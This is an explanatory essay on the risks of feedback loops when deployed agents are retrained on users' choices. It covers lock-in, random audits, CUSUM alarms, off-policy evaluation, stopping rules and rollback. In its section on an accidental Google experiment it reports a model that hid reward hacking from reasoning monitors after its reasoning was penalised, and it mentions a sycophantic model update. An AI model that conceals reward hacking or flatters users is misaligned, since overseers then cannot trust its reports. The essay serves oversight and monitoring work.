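Users who see less variety may also come to want less of it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis by Ferbach and colleagues to users whose tastes move slightly towards the model's average output in every round. If all the training data come from users' choices, any single kind of output can become permanent. Users choose whichever kind starts with a large enough advantage more often, so they see more of it and come to like it more.

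The researchers retrained an image generator for 20 rounds with simulated users. When the users initially liked aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they initially liked cats, cats took over instead. With real pictures making up 90% of the training data, the ten subjects kept nearly equal shares whichever one the users initially liked. The proof that the outcome doesn't depend on this initial preference requires far more real data. At the strength of preference used in the experiment, it applies only if users' choices supply less than one part in ten billion of the training data. The experiment is therefore the better guide to how much real data is enough, though it covers only a few settings.

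In this model, users' tastes end up matching the average output, so whoever selects the reference data also helps determine what users will eventually like. Real data keeps the outputs varied, but it doesn't show what users would have wanted if the system had never existed.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a similar loop for beliefs. Each person has some evidence of their own about a question and also consults a language model. The model learns from everyone's stated views and repeats the combined view to each person. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice and become more confident. The model then learns from their more confident views, and the cycle continues.

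Let $N-1$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the weight that the model gives to each person's view and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the model's. Each round trip between the people and the model multiplies the weight of the old evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is at most 1, new evidence eventually corrects early errors, and everyone's belief approaches the truth. If it is above 1, early errors gain more and more weight, and the group is certain to settle on a false value. For ten dispatchers who share one agent, with both weights at 0.5, the product is 2.5. With a hundred dispatchers, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a large group, so having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in to a false value.

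They also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority on four controversial topics. The people's views varied widely at the start but ended up near one extreme on every topic. However, language models played both the people and the authority, and nobody in the simulation learned anything new about the topics.

They analysed about 838,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT models, measuring the variety of ideas in the users' own messages. On questions of morality, politics and religion, variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes they had data on. Among the most active users, all six measures of the effect showed a loss, but only two were statistically significant. A new version may also change what people use a chatbot for, and the researchers say they don't know why the drops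 occurred. The evidence is stronger for one part of the loop, because the randomised trial with professional analysts found that an agent's arguments can strongly influence people's choices. Nobody has yet shown in an experiment with real users that retraining on those choices completes the loop.

### Remedies and what they cost

Keeping some original data in the training set limits how far a trait can spread. In the city-centre example, suppose that a fixed share of each round's training schedules comes from the original set, where 20% have the trait, and that the other training schedules are winners with $w = 0.9$.

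| Original schedules in each round | Where the trait settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 21.5% |

The same limit applies to good traits. If schedules that start in the city centre win because they really are better, a company whose training data is half original will produce them only 39% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the policy trains on the original schedules directly. Keeping old comparisons for the reward model doesn't stop the policy from converging on one kind of schedule, but restarting from the base policy with a fixed KL reference can limit that convergence.

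Fresh human data are expensive, but a company can save money by making rare cases a larger share of what it collects. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four uncommon subjects to make up at least 8% of the pictures, and assumed that pictures of these subjects cost 25 to 30 times as much as pictures of the cheapest ones. An even mixture of real pictures met the target when it made up 80% of the training data, at a cost of 65,600 units per round. At 50%, it cost 41,000 but left all four subjects below 8%. A mixture weighted towards the rare subjects met the target with only 33% real data and cost 44,043. However, the company has to know in advance which cases it wants to protect.

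Deliberate exploration means making the agent try actions it currently rates as worse. It would help the junior technicians who got only two boiler repairs in 200. If the company gives them 20 instead, the chance that most of the judgments are unfavourable falls from 9% to about 2%. The dispatcher would object to five or six of the 18 extra assignments on average, but can cancel those before anyone sets out, so the main drawback is extra checking. Exploration is harder to justify when nobody can stop a mistake in time.

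A diversity term rewards the policy for varying its outputs. The KL penalty already contains one, because part of it favours spreading probability over many outputs, while the rest favours outputs that are likely under the reference policy. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* introduces a training method that weights the two parts separately, and reports more varied outputs. In the example with the 60% majority, giving the first part a weight of 1 makes the agent propose A 60% of the time, whatever the weight on the other part. But with the same setting, if dispatchers reject a schedule nine times out of ten, the agent still proposes it 10% of the time. A diversity term treats reasonable disagreement and error alike unless someone specifies where variety is welcome.

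Dierking and colleagues let the developer set how often each view should appear in answers to questions on which several views are legitimate. Training then maximises the reward while staying close to those proportions, which someone still has to choose and justify. Another language model judges which view each answer expresses. In their tests, the method raised the reward on one set of values and brought the balance of views on another set closer to the target.

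The term also has to measure the right kind of variety. In the stories that Karouzos and colleagues studied, Think's vocabulary became much more varied while the content became more similar. A reward for unusual wording would have reinforced that change.

Attaching reasons to labels can help the preference learner distinguish quality from a trait that comes with it. If the dispatcher marks "nobody arrives late" as the reason for choosing a schedule, the learner can credit punctuality and not the city centre. Hahm and colleagues identify missing reasons as a cause of the problem but don't test this remedy. Requiring reasons may discourage overrides, and people may repeat the agent's own arguments, as the analysts did. Reasons would also correct only the reward model. The tests with fair reward models show that the trait can still spread if the policy has no good outputs without it.

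For a trait that the company already suspects, matched pairs can help correct both the reward model and the policy. An engineer takes a good schedule, moves the city-centre visits to the afternoon and leaves everything else as similar as possible. If dispatchers choose each version about equally often, their choices give the reward model evidence that the order doesn't matter. Adding the edited schedules to the policy's training examples also trains it to plan well without the trait. Finding traits that nobody suspects is harder. Hahm and colleagues built a detector that looks for answers falling into two distinct groups with different rewards, but its false alarm rate was 56%.

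## Measuring the system from outside the loop and deciding when to stop it

Nobody can build a detector for every trait that might spread, so the company also needs measurements that would reveal a fault it hasn't thought of. These have to come from outside the loop, because once a measure is used in training, a higher score may mean only that the agent has learned to raise it.

Choosing between versions by their scores can also bias a measure. Suppose the company builds ten equally good versions of the scheduling agent and tests each one with a random error whose standard deviation is one point. The best score will be about 1.5 points too high by luck alone. If the company deploys that version, it will report an improvement that customers won't notice. Reinforcement learning makes this kind of choice many thousands of times. It also finds errors that aren't random, and these keep raising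 the score in later tests of the same kind.

### An accidental experiment at Google

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

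*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

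If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted hacking terms would have reported an improvement even though hacking increased.

Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The repair company could make the same mistake if its agent attached a note to each proposal and training penalised notes that mentioned a tight schedule. The agent would probably stop mentioning tight schedules before it stopped proposing them.

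### Keeping raters and test cases out of training

The first safeguard is a set of test cases and human judgments that never enter training. The company also has to limit how often it uses them to choose between versions, which it can do by keeping a working set and a sealed set. Engineers run the working set every week to decide what to release, while someone outside the team runs the sealed set a few times a year. If scores rise on the working set but not on the sealed set, the engineers have probably been tuning the agent to the working set.

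The raters also need to stay outside the loop. Dispatchers from a depot that never uses the agent can judge the agent's schedules without knowing which version made them. Neither their judgments nor any rules that engineers derive from their comments should enter the training data.

A sealed test set goes out of date. Test mornings from January won't include the heat pumps the company starts servicing in May, so the company should add new cases each quarter and report their results separately from results on an unchanged core.

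At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, a team could use the same tests for more than 30 release decisions a week, which gives checkpoints many chances to pass by luck. After its sycophantic update, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some models before launch and give direct feedback. Volunteers may differ from ordinary users, and their feedback is an independent check only if OpenAI doesn't also train on it.

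### Auditing decisions at random

Test cases show how the agent behaves in situations someone selected. To learn how the agent behaves in actual use, the company has to check real decisions, and how the company picks those decisions affects what it learns.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an algorithm that predicts which hospital patients will need readmission within 30 days. If clinicians arrange follow-up appointments for the patients who look most at risk, the remaining patients are healthier than average. Judged on that group alone, the algorithm's high-risk predictions look less reliable than they are, and its low-risk predictions look more reliable. Medical researchers have long known a related problem, verification bias, in which a test's result affects who gets the biopsy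 that would show whether the test was right.

The repair company would make this error if it judged the agent only by assignments that went ahead unchanged, because the dispatcher has already removed some of the bad ones. Checking only the overrides would have the opposite fault. A random audit avoids both:

1. Software selects proposals at random when the agent makes them, before the dispatcher responds.
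2. An auditor judges each proposal against a written standard, using only the information available at the time.
3. The auditor doesn't learn whether the dispatcher overrode the proposal until the judgment is on record.
4. A second auditor repeats a tenth of the judgments, to show how far the standard depends on the person applying it.

The third step matters because knowing an earlier decision can affect the judgment meant to check it. Feng and colleagues note that a hospital may be more likely to readmit a patient whom the algorithm has already rated high-risk.

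The override rate can fall either because the agent improves or because the dispatcher stops checking, and audits can tell the two apart. At June's error rate of 8% and catch rate of 50%, 420 audits would find about 34 wrong proposals, 17 of which the dispatcher had missed. This would estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points, but the catch rate only to within about 17 percentage points. Planting known mistakes, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, measures the catch rate with less work, but only for the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant.

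### How many audits are enough

Suppose uncaught errors make up 1% of proposals in one period, and the company wants to notice if they reach 4% in the next. It audits $n$ proposals in each period. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

At 5% significance, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of samples to pass that threshold (80% power), the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. Solving for $n$ gives

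$$n = 2.8^2 \times \frac{0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.04 \times 0.96}{0.03^2} \approx 420$$

The company would expect about 4 uncaught errors in the first period and 17 in the second. The approximation is rough for counts this small, and a common correction raises the requirement to about 490. At five minutes each, 420 audits take 35 hours. Smaller changes cost far more to detect:

| Rise in uncaught errors | Audits per period |
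|---|---|
| 1% to 4% | 420 |
| 1% to 3% | 770 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives a formula for a similar comparison that yields only 208 cases per group for rates of 1% and 4%. At that size, a typical result just reaches significance, so about half of all experiments would miss the difference. The formula is useful for setting a minimum sample size. Gower-Winter and Krempl call differences too small to detect with the available number of cases "regions of indistinguishability". For a company that can afford 420 audits a month, a doubling from 1% to 2% usually lies in that region.

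#### Watching continuously

Repeating a test at 5% significance every month gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Feng and colleagues recommend methods from statistical process control, which factories use to monitor production. These methods plot a running statistic against a limit and control the chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

One such method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To detect a rise in the rate of uncaught errors from 1% to 4%, it adds $\ln(0.04/0.01) = 1.39$ to a running total for each audited proposal with an uncaught error and subtracts 0.031 for every other audited proposal. About 45 proposals without an uncaught error therefore offset one that has one. The total never goes below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a limit, say 5. By an approximate calculation, this alarm would take about 175 audits to detect a rate of 4%. At a steady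 1%, it would sound falsely about once in 14,000 audits, or nearly three years at 420 audits a month.

The method depends on knowing the normal rate. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) points out that many monitoring methods assume developers know exactly how a system behaved before the change, when in fact they have to estimate it. If the repair company's normal rate is really 2%, the same alarm would sound about every two months even if nothing had changed. The company should spend its first few months of audits measuring the normal rate.

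### Keeping some depots on a frozen policy

An audit can show that errors have risen without showing why. The agent may have got worse, or winter may have brought harder jobs. To tell these apart, the company can choose some depots at random, keep them on a policy that it never updates, and audit them along with the other depots. Winter affects both groups, so a larger rise in errors at the depots that receive updates would suggest a bad update.

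Assigning individual jobs at random would be simpler, but the same dispatcher would see both policies, and habits learned from one would affect judgments of the other. Assigning whole depots avoids this, but proposals from the same depot resemble each other and so provide less information. If the company audits 42 proposals at each of ten depots, and the correlation between proposals at the same depot is only 0.02, it needs 1.8 times as many audits in each group, or about 760.

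Comparing the updated policy with the frozen one measures the effect of the updates. A depot without an agent is still needed to measure the effect of having one at all. The frozen policy will also fall behind as the business changes, so it becomes easier to beat each year.

Random assignment can also show whether the system changes the outcomes used to judge it. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose giving each case one of two predictions at random, before anyone trains or deploys a model, and comparing the outcomes. Suppose the scheduling software randomly forecasts either 30 or 45 minutes for each visit. If technicians take longer when they see the longer forecast, later forecasts will look accurate partly because technicians follow them. The test assumes the effect is similar in every case. If experienced technicians slow down and new ones hurry, the effects could cancel out and the test would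 miss them.

### Estimating a new policy's value from the log

Some policies are too risky to test by deploying them. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the value of a new policy from data that another policy produced. For each decision, the log must contain the situation $x$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ with which the old policy chose that action (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020, *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*). Companies can easily leave out the probability, and it is hard to reconstruct later.

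The value of a new policy $\pi$ is its average reward. Multiplying and dividing by the old policy's probabilities changes nothing:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\, r(x,a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the actions that the old policy takes, so the company can estimate it from the log:

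$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

This is the inverse-propensity estimate. An action that the new policy would take twice as often as the old one counts double.

Suppose the log contains 100 similar boiler repairs, nobody overrode any of the assignments, and a visit earns a reward of 1 if the technician arrives on time. The old policy chose Ana 70% of the time, Ben 20% and Carl 10%. The new policy would choose Ben 70% of the time.

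| Technician | Old policy | New policy | Visits | On time | Weight | On time × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 20% | 70 | 42 | 0.29 | 12 |
| Ben | 20% | 70% | 20 | 18 | 3.5 | 63 |
| Carl | 10% | 10% | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Under the old policy, 65% of visits were on time. The estimate for the new policy is 80%, but 63 of those 80 percentage points come from Ben's 20 visits. If two more of his visits had been late, the estimate would have been 73%.

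#### Actions that the old policy never took

Another policy might send Ben half the time and Dana, a new technician who isn't in the log, the other half. Ben's weight is 2.5, so the estimate is 18 × 2.5 out of 100, or 45%, whether Dana is always late or always on time. If she is on time for 95% of visits, the policy's true value is 92.5%. Logging more visits under the old policy wouldn't correct the estimate, because none of them would include Dana.

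In effect, the estimate gives every untried action a reward of zero. Zero is the lowest possible reward if the reward counts successes, but the highest if it counts penalties. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes untried actions 60% of the time and each of those actions has a true reward of −1, the estimate misses 0.6 of its losses. The bad policy's estimated value is then −0.1, the same as the good policy's, however much data there is. A loop that penalises overrides also uses rewards of zero or below, so it could favour a new policy because nobody has had a chance to object to it.

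The average weight should be close to 1, so checking it is a quick way to spot a problem. It is exactly 1 in the table, but 0.5 for the policy that uses Dana, because half of that policy's choices are missing from the log.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle untried actions: forbidding them, using a model to predict their rewards, and considering only policies that seldom take them. They found the last particularly effective. In a feedback loop, though, forbidding untried actions would make any earlier loss of variety permanent, and using a model's predictions brings back the errors that the evaluation was meant to catch. It is better to give every acceptable action some probability from the start.

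How much probability each action should get depends on what the company knows. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows that choosing uniformly gives the best worst-case accuracy when the company knows nothing about the rewards or future policies. When the company knows more, uniform choice can require far more data than necessary. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations concentrated on promising ones gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 uniform ones. If the company knows both the new policy and the rewards, the best logging probability for each action is proportional to the new policy's probability times the square root of the expected reward. For the policy in the table, that means sending Ana 17% of the time, Ben 75% and Carl 8%.

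#### What the log cannot show

Overrides complicate the estimate because they prevent anyone from seeing how the agent's own choice would have turned out. Dropping the overridden cases leaves the biased sample that Feng and colleagues warn about. An auditor's judgment can serve as the reward instead of the outcome, because an auditor can judge a proposal whether or not it was carried out.

The method also suits single decisions better than long sequences. The weights for successive decisions multiply, so a day with ten jobs, each with a weight of 3.5, would have a weight of about 276,000. One unusual day could then dominate the estimate.

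The most serious limit of off-policy evaluation in a feedback loop is that the log only records how people reacted to the old policy, so it can't show how the dispatcher's standards would shift after six months with the new one. Off-policy evaluation can rule out bad candidates with little effort, but a policy that passes still needs to be released gradually, with audits.

### Four statistics for drift

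Audits are slow, so a company will also want statistics that it can compute for every version. Each of these four can miss a serious fault:

| Statistic | What a change suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between learned and held-out reward | Overoptimisation | Faults that the held-out raters don't notice, and behaviour that the agent never tries |
| Distance from the reference policy | The agent has moved away from behaviour that people have judged | Whether the move is an improvement, and large changes in rare situations |
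| Variety of outputs | Distributional collapse | Varied wording that hides similar content, and faults that all the outputs share |
| Agreement between raters over time | A change in people's standards | A change that all the raters have made together |

The company should measure how often the reward model and the held-out raters rank a pair of schedules the same way, because scores from different reward models aren't directly comparable. Wolf and colleagues compared the scores from their learned and true reward models every 300 training steps, using 2,000 instructions kept out of training. They first rescaled the scores so that two reward models leading to the same ranking of policies would count as equal. Because training pushes the policy towards the highest scores, the company should also report agreement separately for the top-scoring tenth of schedules.

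The KL divergence from the base policy is easy to compute, but its average can hide large changes that affect few customers. A policy that is unchanged for 98% of customers and has a divergence of 5 for the rest has an average of only 0.1. This matters because a policy can learn to exploit a small group, as the simulated chatbot did with the 2% of users who were gameable. The company should look at the situations with the largest divergence, and measure it from the base policy, not from last week's policy.

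The company can measure the variety in the agent's plans by having it plan the same morning 20 times and counting how often two of the plans differ in something that matters, such as who gets the difficult jobs. Simple counts of what the agent does, such as the edit rate that Cursor's engineers monitored, are useful too.

Two dispatchers might agree on 80% of pairs in both January and June even if both had got used to tight schedules in between, so the company should also show them January's pairs again. If dispatchers normally reverse 12% of their judgments when they repeat them a week later, but reverse 25% after five months, something besides carelessness has changed.

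The statistics are more informative together. If the gap and the distance both grow, that points to overoptimisation. If the gap stays small while dispatchers reverse their old judgments, the reward model probably reflects a change in their standards, and the company has to decide which standard it wants.

### When to stop

The company should write its stopping rules before deployment, when nobody has a favourable result to defend. For the scheduling agent they might look like this:

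| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The CUSUM total reaches its limit | Stops updating the policy and reward model, and carries out extra audits |
| The extra audits confirm the rise, and the frozen depots don't share it | Restores the last sound version |
| One proposal could have caused an injury | Takes the agent out of service and schedules by hand |
| The month's audits don't take place | Releases no new version |

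Without the last rule, a company too busy to audit would go on training an agent that nobody is checking.

Updates can also outpace the audits. The repair company takes a month to complete 420 audits and releases about four versions in that time. A loop like Cursor's could produce more than 140. In both cases, monthly audits are too infrequent to evaluate each version separately. The repair company can slow its releases or limit how far any new version may move from the last one that passed an audit. The limit should apply to individual kinds of job as well as to the average.

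### Rolling back the policy and the reward model

Suppose the version that the company deployed in week 20 was the first with a fault, and the alarm comes at the end of week 24. Restoring only the policy from week 19 would be a temporary fix, because the next round would train it against a reward model that has learned from the faulty version's data and may have caused the fault. Restoring only the reward model leaves the faulty policy in service, and further training may not repair it, as Wolf and colleagues found with policies that had overoptimised badly.

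The company therefore has to restore both from week 19. It should also restore the reference policy for the KL penalty and clear any notes the agent has kept since then. It can do this only if it stores these parts together for every version.

The reactions from weeks 20 to 24 need quarantine, meaning the company keeps them but stops training on them. Training on them is risky even when they are a small part of the record. After two years of weekly rounds, five weeks make up about 5% of the data. In experiments by Hahm and colleagues, an unwanted keyword spread widely when only 5% of the comparisons favoured it.

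Deleting the data would also be a mistake, because the overrides from those weeks may be the best evidence of what went wrong. Cursor's agent learned to produce broken tool calls because training discarded them. Independent raters can rejudge a random sample of the quarantined schedules, which can then return to training with the new labels. A reward model trained on examples where the fault is labeled as a fault is less likely to reward it again. To find the affected data, the company needs to record which version produced each reaction and which reactions went into each reward model.

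Public accounts of live systems cover only some of these procedures. OpenAI said it took a day to roll back GPT-4o so that the service would stay stable, and Jackson and colleagues describe tests and monitoring at Cursor. Neither account includes random audits, a long-term group kept on a frozen policy, restoring an earlier reward model or quarantining data. No developer of a live feedback loop seems to have publicly described using all four, so the procedures here draw more on medical monitoring and statistics than on reported experience with such loops.

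A rollback also can't undo how the people in the loop have adapted. A dispatcher who has spent five weeks getting used to back-to-back visits may find the old version's schedules wasteful and override more of them. The company should keep those overrides out of training until independent raters have judged some of the same schedules. Otherwise the restored reward model will start relearning the fault from the dispatcher's overrides.
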